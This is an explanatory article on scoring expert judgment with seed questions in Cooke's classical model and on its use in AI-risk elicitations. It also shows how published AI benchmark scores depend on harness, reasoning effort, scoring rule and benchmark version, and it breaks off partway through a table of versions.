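# Known facts about AI as test questions for AI experts

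## What is a seed question, and how does it score an expert?

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities and combining them into one distribution. Governments and companies use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the toxicity of a gas to humans or the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets. A question about that quantity is called a target question. A seed question (also called a calibration question or seed variable) is one whose answer the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts do not. In some elicitations, the analyst asks the same experts both seed and target questions, then weights each expert's target judgments in proportion to how well that expert did on the seed questions.

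Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are an obvious case for elicitation, and people in the field publish many numbers that could serve as seeds. One example is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. Researchers publish benchmark scores for almost every new model. Another is the price companies charge per token, the piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one unit. A third is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The method for scoring experts on seeds developed outside AI, in work on nuclear safety, toxic chemicals and flood defences.

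### Why test experts on what somebody already knows

Nobody can check an expert's estimate for a target question before the decision has to be made, so most panels rely on credentials, which are a poor guide to performance. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with measured performance.

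Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that seeds must exist wherever elicitation makes sense. Elicitation makes sense for quantities that are measurable in principle but haven't been measured, and that someone can have expertise on. For example, nobody measures the toxicity of a substance to humans because doing so would harm people, but toxicologists have measurements for other species, and these supply the seeds. Elicitation is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and impossible for the inclinations of a god, which nobody can be an expert on because there is nothing to measure.

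The argument establishes only that relevant measurements exist. Someone still has to accept that skill on the seed questions carries over to the target. Cooke and Goossens leave this to whoever commissioned the study, asking whether an expert who gave narrow, badly wrong ranges on the seeds should have as much influence as one whose narrow ranges contained the answers. If whoever commissioned the study thinks so, seed questions are of no use to them.

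### Four bins and a p-value

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model with colleagues in the late 1980s. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and tests how well the data support it.

For every question, seed or target, the expert states three quantiles. Suppose the question is what percentage of a benchmark's tasks a certain model solved, and the expert answers 30, 50 and 70. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure lies at or below 30, a 50% chance that it lies at or below 50, and a 95% chance that it lies at or below 70. Her three numbers cut the scale into four bins, and her own statements fix the probability of each:

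p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst then takes the N seed questions and counts the share of answers that fell in each of her bins, s₁ to s₄. If her probabilities are right, s should come out near p. The distance between them is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ), summed over the four bins,

where an empty bin contributes zero. If the answers fall into the bins independently and with the stated probabilities, T follows, for large N, a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of that test, the probability that a perfectly accurate expert would show a distance of T or more by bad luck:

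C = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

Here is the calculation for an expert with ten seed questions. Two of the correct answers fell in the lowest bin, four in the second, three in the third and one in the highest.

| Bin | Expected answers | Actual answers | Actual × ln(actual / expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5% to 50% | 4.5 | 4 | −0.47 |
| 50% to 95% | 4.5 | 3 | −1.22 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
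| Sum | 10 | 10 | 1.78 |

Twice the sum is T, about 3.56, and the p-value is about 0.31. An expert with exactly the right probabilities would do at least this badly on roughly three in ten sets of ten questions, so this result gives no good reason to doubt her probabilities.

The classical model gives this record a score of 0.31, which may seem lenient, since three of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have held nine. Colson and Cooke calculate that a good expert would have three or more such misses with probability 0.07. That is a binomial probability based only on whether each answer fell inside or outside the range. The classical model's score covers all four bins, including the balance of answers around the median, and only this score goes into the weights.

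With ten seed questions, the best possible record is one answer in each outer bin and four in each inner bin, which scores 0.83 rather than 1. If the bins hold three, three, two and two answers, so that half the answers miss the 90% range, the score falls to 0.014. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that ten seeds separate experts only when the differences between them are gross. A common rule for such tests requires five expected observations in every bin, which would take a hundred seed questions. Practitioners often accept one, but ten seeds give only half of one in each outer bin. Ten is a compromise that limits the demand on experts' patience, and Cooke defends it on the ground that differences within real panels are usually large.

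Across 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, Colson and Cooke found only 87 experts with a statistical accuracy above 0.05 and 233 below it. About a third of all the experts scored under 0.0001. The experts were established in their fields and were answering questions from those fields.

The chi-square step also requires the seeds to be independent of one another, which practitioners seldom check. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines seeds that share a common driver, such as the same indicator in several regions. One surprise in the driver pushes many answers into the same bin, so a single error is counted many times. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts fell below 0.05 on the standard score, when only 5% should have. He estimates that in three real studies with related seeds, 18 to 21 questions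 carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. One AI model's scores on a dozen similar benchmarks would be dependent seeds of this kind.

### Information, weight and the combined distribution

An expert can protect her statistical accuracy by stating ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score counts against this. For each question the analyst fixes a range, the smallest interval that holds every expert's quantiles and the answer, usually stretched by 10% at both ends. A flat distribution over that range stands for knowing nothing (analysts use a flat distribution on a logarithmic scale where people think in orders of magnitude). The information score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from flatness, averaged over the questions:

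I = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rᵢₖ)

Here rᵢₖ is the fraction of question i's range that the expert's bin k covers. For the benchmark question, with a range from 0 to 100, the quantiles 30, 50 and 70 give bins that cover 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range, and a score of 0.55. An expert who says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width roughly doubles the score here, which agrees with Cooke's rule of thumb. The score doesn't depend on whether the expert was right, so anyone can raise it by moving the quantiles closer together.

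The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that her statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off α:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude. Accuracy therefore has a much larger effect on the product, and information matters mostly when experts are about equally accurate. Suppose the expert who scores 0.31 for accuracy in the table averages 0.55 on information, and a colleague with ranges half as wide averages 1.15 but has the record that scores 0.014 for accuracy. Their products are 0.17 and 0.016. Without a cut-off, the first expert gets about 92% of the weight and the second 8%. With an accuracy cut-off of 0.05, the second gets nothing.

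For each target question the analyst then averages the experts' probability densities f with these weights:

f(combined) = Σ wₑ fₑ / Σ wₑ, summed over the experts e

The literature calls the combined distribution a "decision maker". Its shape depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' quantiles or their densities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, imagine one expert whose 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range, though both experts thought the value was almost certain not to be there. Averaging their densities spreads the probability over both experts' ranges.

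The theory requires a cut-off, α, but does not determine its value. The standard choice is the α that gives the combined distribution the highest product of accuracy and information when it is scored on the seeds as if it were an expert. Cooke notes that this usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Some analysts prefer a fixed threshold of 0.05 or 0.01, and others set α so low that every expert gets some weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens collected, the optimised version gave all the weight to a single expert. They tell uneasy clients that a zero weight means the others had already contributed what this expert knew. That explanation fits a good expert who adds nothing new, but it hardly fits the many experts whose accuracy was under 0.0001.

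A variant called item weights uses the information score for each question separately, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question gets less weight on that question only.

### Which questions can serve as seeds

Seed questions differ in when their answers become available. Some are about past facts that the analyst already knows at the interview, and others are about values that become known soon afterwards. For example, a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, described by Colson and Cooke, asked nine experts 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006. Nobody knew the values yet, but two US government agencies later published them in their annual reports.

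An analyst can score answers about a past fact without waiting, but an expert may remember the fact or look it up. A question that resolves later avoids this problem and is closer to forecasting, which many target questions require. However, the analyst has to wait for the result and trust that the figure will appear in the form the question described.

Seeds also differ in how close they are to the experts' own work. A Dutch study of dike failure used the ratio of predicted to measured water levels at about 2 metres above the baseline as a seed, and its target was the same ratio above 3.5 metres, which is about as close as a seed can get. A study for a property investor used less direct seeds. They were published indices of prime office rents in large Dutch cities, while the targets were rents in the firm's own buildings. In AI, a less direct seed might be a question on chip prices for someone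 who designs benchmarks. She should have a rough idea of the answer, and the question tests whether she knows how rough it is, but it is weaker evidence of how well she knows her own subject.

Seed questions should not be too far from the expert's field. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better on them than laypeople, and results on them do not predict results on questions from the expert's field. So the skill that the classical model measures is not, or not only, a general talent for stating ranges.

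A seed question can also fail even when it falls within the experts' field. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel on space debris whose seeds were the numbers of tracked fragments that entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. In another study, traders estimated the next day's opening price of the Amsterdam stock exchange. Their statistical accuracy scores were excellent, but they predicted the price no better than a historical average did, so experts can score well without special insight.

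The formula puts each answer into one of four bins, so the answer must be a single number. It must be accurate enough that any error doesn't move it across a quantile. It must also be settled, since a later revision could move it into another bin and change the expert's weight. And the experts must not already know it, or the questions would test their memory. A measured water level meets these conditions well enough. The standard model has no term for uncertainty about the answer, so it needs some modification to score experts against uncertain figures.

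### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

An alternative is to skip the seed questions and weight every expert equally. Cooke and Goossens say that no theorem guarantees that performance weights do better, and that it is easy to construct cases where they do worse. Whether they do better therefore has to be tested with data.

Performance weighting nearly always wins on the seed questions used to set the weights. In Cooke's tally of 58 studies, it had the higher product of accuracy and information in 53. This is a weak test because the analyst tuned the weights to the same questions. The proper comparison is on the target questions, but by 2008 their answers were known for only two of the 45 panels. Researchers therefore split the seed questions, compute the weights on one part and score the weighted combination on the rest.

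Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies, using 80% of the seeds to set the weights. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to pick the eight, and they averaged over all of them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by luck about twice in ten million tries if each method were equally likely to win. The gain came from narrower distributions, while average statistical accuracy was somewhat worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who cares more about avoiding overconfidence than about sharp estimates could take this as a reason to keep equal weights.

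The same paper has a comparison of point predictions that is easy to misquote. Its baseline is the simple average of the experts' medians, and it reports that three methods land closer to the truth than this baseline:

- the median of the performance-weighted distribution, by 58%
- a performance-weighted average of the medians, by 43%
- the median of the equal-weighted distribution, by 29%

The 58% means that the baseline's typical error was 1.58 times as large as that of the performance-weighted combination. The advantage over equal weights is smaller, because the typical error of the equal-weighted distribution's median was only about 1.2 times as large (1.58 divided by 1.29). Cooke and colleagues don't describe splitting the seeds into training and test sets for this comparison, which probably makes the performance weights look even better.

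They also tested whether experts differ by more than chance. For each panel, they shuffled the answers among the experts a thousand times, so that each simulated expert had a mix of real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were noise, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. They still estimate that the differences could be noise in roughly a fifth of panels. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of weighting schemes because it does not depend on how anyone combines the experts' answers.

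Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, raised the best-known objections. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report honestly on each question, and whether the method holds up on questions that were not used to set the weights. To test the second, he removed one seed at a time, predicted it from the others, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. A result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five.

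Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, confirmed the half of Clemen's numbers he checked but disputed the procedure. Removing a seed raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, so they have more influence on the prediction for that seed, and the bias repeats with every seed. Cooke split the seeds of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. The classical model won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which he calculated had a 0.0012 probability of happening by chance. That figure is somewhat too favourable because the two comparisons from each study share the same experts. Later work has mostly supported him. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance of Cooke's classical model*, found strong support for the model using iterative cross-validation. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators,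 though they have made much of the data public.

The reply is only partial on honesty. Cooke proved that, over a large number of questions, an expert maximises her expected weight by stating quantiles that match her true average beliefs. The proof does not cover individual questions, so Clemen's point about them stands. Cooke argues that scores for single questions can favour the wrong expert. He imagines two forecasters who give the same mix of rain probabilities over 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days marked 5%, on 15% of those marked 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is under 50% and always rains when it is over 50%. The quadratic score, a standard question-by-question score, puts the second ahead, 0.835 to 0.665, although her stated probabilities are badly off. The example also partly supports the quadratic score, since anyone who noticed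 the second forecaster's pattern could predict the rain perfectly. But noticing it takes a long record, and an analyst with ten seeds and one unrepeatable target has to use the probabilities as stated.

Franco Flandoli and colleagues tested the classical model in 2011 with 70–30 splits of the seeds, and Calleo lists them and Clemen among critics who find the weights too sensitive to the choice of seeds. Cooke's own data show this sensitivity in single panels. For 8 of the 16 seeds in the Dutch property study, dropping that seed alone changed the combined distribution by about as much as the experts differed from one another. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of them ranged from none to all of the weight depending on which 13 seeds the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues conclude that splitting the seeds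 validates the weighting method, not the particular weights of any one panel.

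## Have AI experts been tested on known AI facts?

Researchers have begun asking expert panels for probabilities about AI, mostly about the harm it could do. Three panels from 2025 and 2026 estimated how AI affects cyberattacks or rated a long list of AI risks. In all three, the analysts gave every expert equal weight, so no expert's record on questions with known answers affected the result. In the closest thing to a test on known AI facts, two researchers asked panels of language models, not people, to estimate benchmark scores that were already public.

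### A pilot with two camps

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, published a pilot with cybersecurity experts in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. They based the question on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles taken from hacking competitions. The time the fastest human team needed for each puzzle gives a rough scale of difficulty. The experts saw five puzzles, with times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the group's probability of success. Without a model the probability was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had supplied in another study.

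The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think and then revise. IDEA does not push the experts towards a consensus, and the analyst combines their final answers mathematically. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision.

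SaferAI invited 20 people and 11 accepted. Two of these couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered everything. Murray and colleagues then excluded the answers of two experts, because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. That was a check on understanding, and it did not measure how close anyone's estimates were to the truth. It left five people for the harder puzzles, in two separate discussion groups. Their estimates for the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team 244 minutes, were:

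| Expert | Group | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that the model would add little, because real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle. The five final answers average 48%, but no panelist gave an answer close to that.

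Murray and colleagues took plain averages and fitted a curve through them that gives less weight to puzzles on which the experts disagreed. The disagreement therefore widened the uncertainty, but the design could not show which group was nearer the truth. Seed questions about Cybench scores would have helped only partly, because the two groups disagreed about what a score implies for real attacks, and an expert can know every published score and still be wrong about that. Seed questions might still have caught the misreadings. If an expert misunderstands a question that has the same form and a known answer, the analyst has a chance to notice before the target answers are in.

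### Practice questions and planted errors

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), published by SaferAI in December, sets out a fuller procedure. It divides an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts estimate these factors for about five levels of AI capability, again using the IDEA protocol.

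Security specialists may have little practice with probabilities, so SaferAI prepares them with forecasting advice and "simple calibration exercises". It also brings in superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to question the experts' reasoning. The analysts combine the experts' answers in a simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and uses that person's answers throughout, so an expert who did badly in the exercises counts as much as one who did well.

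Murray and colleagues ran one test with planted errors. A cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities for a scenario without AI, and the team had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test was inventive, but it involved one person and three false items, and a reviewer who objected to everything would also have passed. The correct values were the team's own estimates, not measured facts, so his objections show that he shared the team's view of what was plausible. That agreement is some reassurance about his judgment and the team's.

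### Agreement with the group

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five capability levels. They worked in two rounds, with an online discussion in between.

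No true answers existed for these estimates, so Murray and colleagues checked the experts against one another. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's range on each estimate and the distance of the expert's best guess from the group average. They called this "coherence to consensus". An expert scores near 1 if her ranges are wide when her best guess is far from the group average and narrow when it is close. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

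The coherence score tests whether experts take disagreement into account, and it can penalise the one who is right. Suppose that eight experts put a quantity near 40, while the ninth says 12 with a narrow range, and the true value is 10. The ninth expert's coherence score falls because she is confident and far from the group. On a seed question with the same answers, the classical model would instead penalise the other eight if their ranges were narrow. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value.

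The ranges are also hard to compare. Under the IDEA protocol, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between them. A range held with 60% confidence should be narrower than one held with 90% confidence, but the coherence score uses only the width. Cooke's formula requires the same quantiles from every expert. The analysts could estimate these from the distributions they fitted to each expert's answers, so the format would not rule out seed questions. The workload would not rule them out either, since ten seed questions would add only a fifth to the 50 estimates.

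The coherence scores did not change any expert's weight, because the simulation again picked experts with equal probability. Two experts gave answers that were odd for reasons unrelated to consensus. One estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline, and the other gave identical estimates for every capability level of a factor.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model answer in the role of five different security experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Without known answers to similar questions, the analysts cannot tell whether the human estimates were too high or the model's too low.

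### Credentials at a larger scale

A bigger panel doesn't remove the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

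To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The experts then chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, which left between 34 and 163 people for each risk. Selection therefore relied on credentials and self-assessment, and the published probabilities are panel averages that were not weighted by accuracy. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard under which 10% would agree with 1%.

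The study did take one known fact into account. Pilot testing showed that its original threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, $10 billion, was too low because some of the risks were already estimated to cause more damage than that each year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. Current annual losses of this kind are close to what the panel was asked to predict, and they would make good seed questions if they could be measured well enough.

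### Language models tested on benchmark scores

SaferAI did test its simulated experts on some known answers, by checking whether the language model could predict Cybench solving times from descriptions of the puzzles. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went much further. They built panels of five language-model "experts", each with a different professional profile, and tested them on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. In each test they hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the remaining scores with descriptions of the agents and tasks, and asked for the missing number. (An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it act on a computer.)

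| Benchmark | Hidden scores | Average error, two leading models | Error when guessing the average of the other agents | Correlation, names hidden | Correlation, names shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 5.7 and 6.1 points | 12.3 points | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5 and 4.9 points | 20.0 points | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 5.6 and 4.9 points | 16.7 points | −0.40 | 0.92 |

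Estimates from the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 across the three benchmarks. Llama-4 Maverick, the weakest of the three other models, reached only 0.74 on Cybench. The overall correlation on BountyBench was 0.95 to 0.97, but the benchmark has three types of task, and some are much easier than others. Knowing only the average for each type is enough to reach 0.79. The table gives the correlation within each type, 0.71, which better measures whether the panel could tell the agents apart.

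Most of the skill came from knowing the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlations dropped to 0.30 or below zero. Negative values are unsurprising in this set-up because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average tends to guess lower when the hidden score is higher. Revealing the names let the panel use what it had learned in training about which systems are stronger. Memorized scores are an unlikely explanation for BountyBench and CyberGym, which came out after both leading models' knowledge cutoffs, but an early version of Cybench came out before them.

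This is close to a set of seed questions, and the same items could be given to people. Unlike Cooke's test, it scores the panel's best guesses and not its ranges. The language models' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say the ranges should not be read as confidence intervals, because the panelists gave "plausible" ranges with no stated probability. The experiment therefore cannot give the panelists a statistical accuracy score.

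The task was also easier than forecasting, because a panel that sees 19 scores can usually place the twentieth between two of them. The largest deviation on CyberGym was for a hidden agent that had outperformed all the agents shown, so its score could not be placed this way. Most questions about future AI systems also require estimates outside the range of known scores.

Lorenz and Fritz did not give simulated experts more weight for doing well on the benchmark tests. They used the tests to judge the whole procedure, and combined the panelists' answers with means or medians. They also reran a 2019 elicitation on ice sheets and sea level, using Cooke's equal-weight combination, which needs no seed questions. They treat accuracy on known scores as necessary for trusting the method, but not as proof that it can estimate the probability of a ransomware attack.

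A quiz by the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini is closer to the answer format of Cooke's classical model, since it asks readers for 90% intervals on AI quantities. An analyst could count how many of the true values fall inside the intervals. The quiz does not ask for a median, so each answer gives three bins instead of Cooke's four. Readers use the quiz to test themselves, so there is no panel whose judgments need weighting.

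### Whether missing outcomes rule out seed questions

Researchers in AI risk modelling know that their estimates lack this kind of check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says of estimates made by language models that "calibration against ground truth remains a key unresolved challenge". It adds that the human baseline is uncertain too, since groups of human experts diverge. SaferAI staff co-wrote this paper and all three cyber studies, so the four papers reflect the practice of one overlapping group more than that of the whole field.

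Jackson and colleagues point out that an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. This is a strong reason why nobody can validate a whole risk model today, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the experts untested. The classical model was designed for quantities with no observed outcomes, such as the toxicity of a gas to humans.

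It is harder to find seed questions that are close enough to the target. Jackson and colleagues see benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, but not of how likely or harmful its use would be. Records of real attacks are more relevant, but estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and the records often don't show whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing risk models with the results of controlled trials in which novices attempt a task with and without an AI system. If an analyst asked experts to predict the results of such a trial before its publication, each measured effect could serve as a seed question about the step from benchmark to attack, on which SaferAI's first panel disagreed.

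## How firm is a published benchmark score?

Benchmark scores are easy to find, but each one depends on more than the AI model tested. It also depends on the tasks, the harness (the software around the model during the test, such as its tools, memory and prompts) and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. The score can also change with the number of attempts, the rule for success, the date and the organisation that ran the test. The classical model needs a single settled number, and a question that leaves any of these open can have several correct answers.

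Chance and faulty tasks also make scores uncertain, but in recent cases they have usually changed scores less than changes of definition have.

### Twelve scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people took. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. All twelve are for the "semi-private" set, 55 games that the foundation does not publish. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives them by harness and reasoning effort:

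| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and by about 3 on the Provider Adapter. More effort does not always help, since Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. The two figures most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result on each harness and come from different effort settings.

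The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long (compaction). OpenAI tested both features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. With the two features on, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Its official score was 7.8%, because the official leaderboard uses the harder semi-private games.

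Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The opening of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% without naming the harness. An expert who follows the news may therefore remember a correct score from a different harness than the one the analyst is asking about. If she gives quantiles of 50, 65 and 85, then 62.7% falls in her second bin and 99.9% in her top bin.

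ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats every provider alike. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people get in its products. An analyst can avoid this dispute by naming the harness in the seed question. The foundation's own policy has also changed. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that its official leaderboard would use no harness beyond one short prompt common to all models. Since September it has reported scores under both harnesses, so a question written in July about the official score of OpenAI's next model would have ended up with two answers.

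Harnesses that researchers build for particular games can have an even larger effect. The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, with a harness from Duke University. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game.

### What counts as solving a task

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can do long jobs on a computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several applications. Each of its 108 tasks has about 27 checkpoints on average. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, score the same runs in two ways. If sᵢ is the share of credit earned on task i, from 0 to 1, then

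partial score = the average of all sᵢ

all-or-nothing score = the share of tasks with sᵢ = 1

An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get 96% on the partial score and 0% on the score that counts only fully completed tasks.

| Model | Tool calls per step | All-or-nothing | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
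| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |

When allowed several tool calls per step, Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by five points under all-or-nothing scoring but trails it by half a point under partial credit. This setting adds 4.3 points to Opus 4.7's all-or-nothing score but does not raise its partial-credit score.

Later users of the benchmark have added further variants. *RSIAgent* (2026) covers only the 82 tasks that run offline, from an August release, whereas XLANG Lab used all 108 from a June release. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% all-or-nothing and 53.3% partial for its largest model, which puts it ahead of Opus 4.8 on all-or-nothing scoring but behind on partial scoring. Figures can also differ within a paper. XLANG Lab's results table gives Opus 4.8 a partial score of 54.8%, while the discussion gives its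 best as 54.2%.

The number of attempts matters just as much. The News International, in *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, describes a 2026 preprint from Yale University that re-graded six physics benchmarks. On one of them, CritPt, a leading model went from about 32% to 94.4%. The researchers had dropped faulty problems, which left 54, and the new figure is "pass@4", which normally means that at least one of four attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in four is

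1 − (1 − p)⁴

A model with a 51% chance of success on every attempt would reach about 94%. This is only a rough guide because real problems differ in difficulty, but extra attempts could account for a large part of the rise. According to the article, the two scores are not directly comparable.

Some tests require success on every attempt, which lowers the score. A model that is right 99% of the time gets ten out of ten answers right only about 90% of the time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on an exam that Google DeepMind released in December 2026 to measure how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%.

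### Who ran the test, and on which version

Terminal-Bench gives agents jobs to do in a computer's command line. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares this with two other runs of the same model, one by Anthropic, a competitor, which scored about 83%, and a reproduction for the benchmark's public leaderboard, which scored about 81%. Both of these runs used mini-SWE-agent, the harness that Anthropic used for its own models. The two-point difference between them is probably due to chance and small differences in set-up. Most of the remaining gap of five to seven points probably comes from the harness, since OpenAI has an incentive to use the one that suits its model best. The gap amounts to only four to six of the 89 tasks, but it is enough to narrow or reverse GPT-5.5's lead over the Claude models.

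Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem by using fixed conventions. Vals AI, for example, ran every model on Terminal-Bench with the same harness and one attempt per task. Evaluations are not always financially independent of AI developers, though. Marten reports in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and three other organisations support the official leaderboard's runs.

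The name of the benchmark is not enough either, because Terminal-Bench has had six versions in about eighteen months. Snorkel AI lists the first five, and Artificial Analysis, in *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, had added the sixth by late November 2026:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder set |
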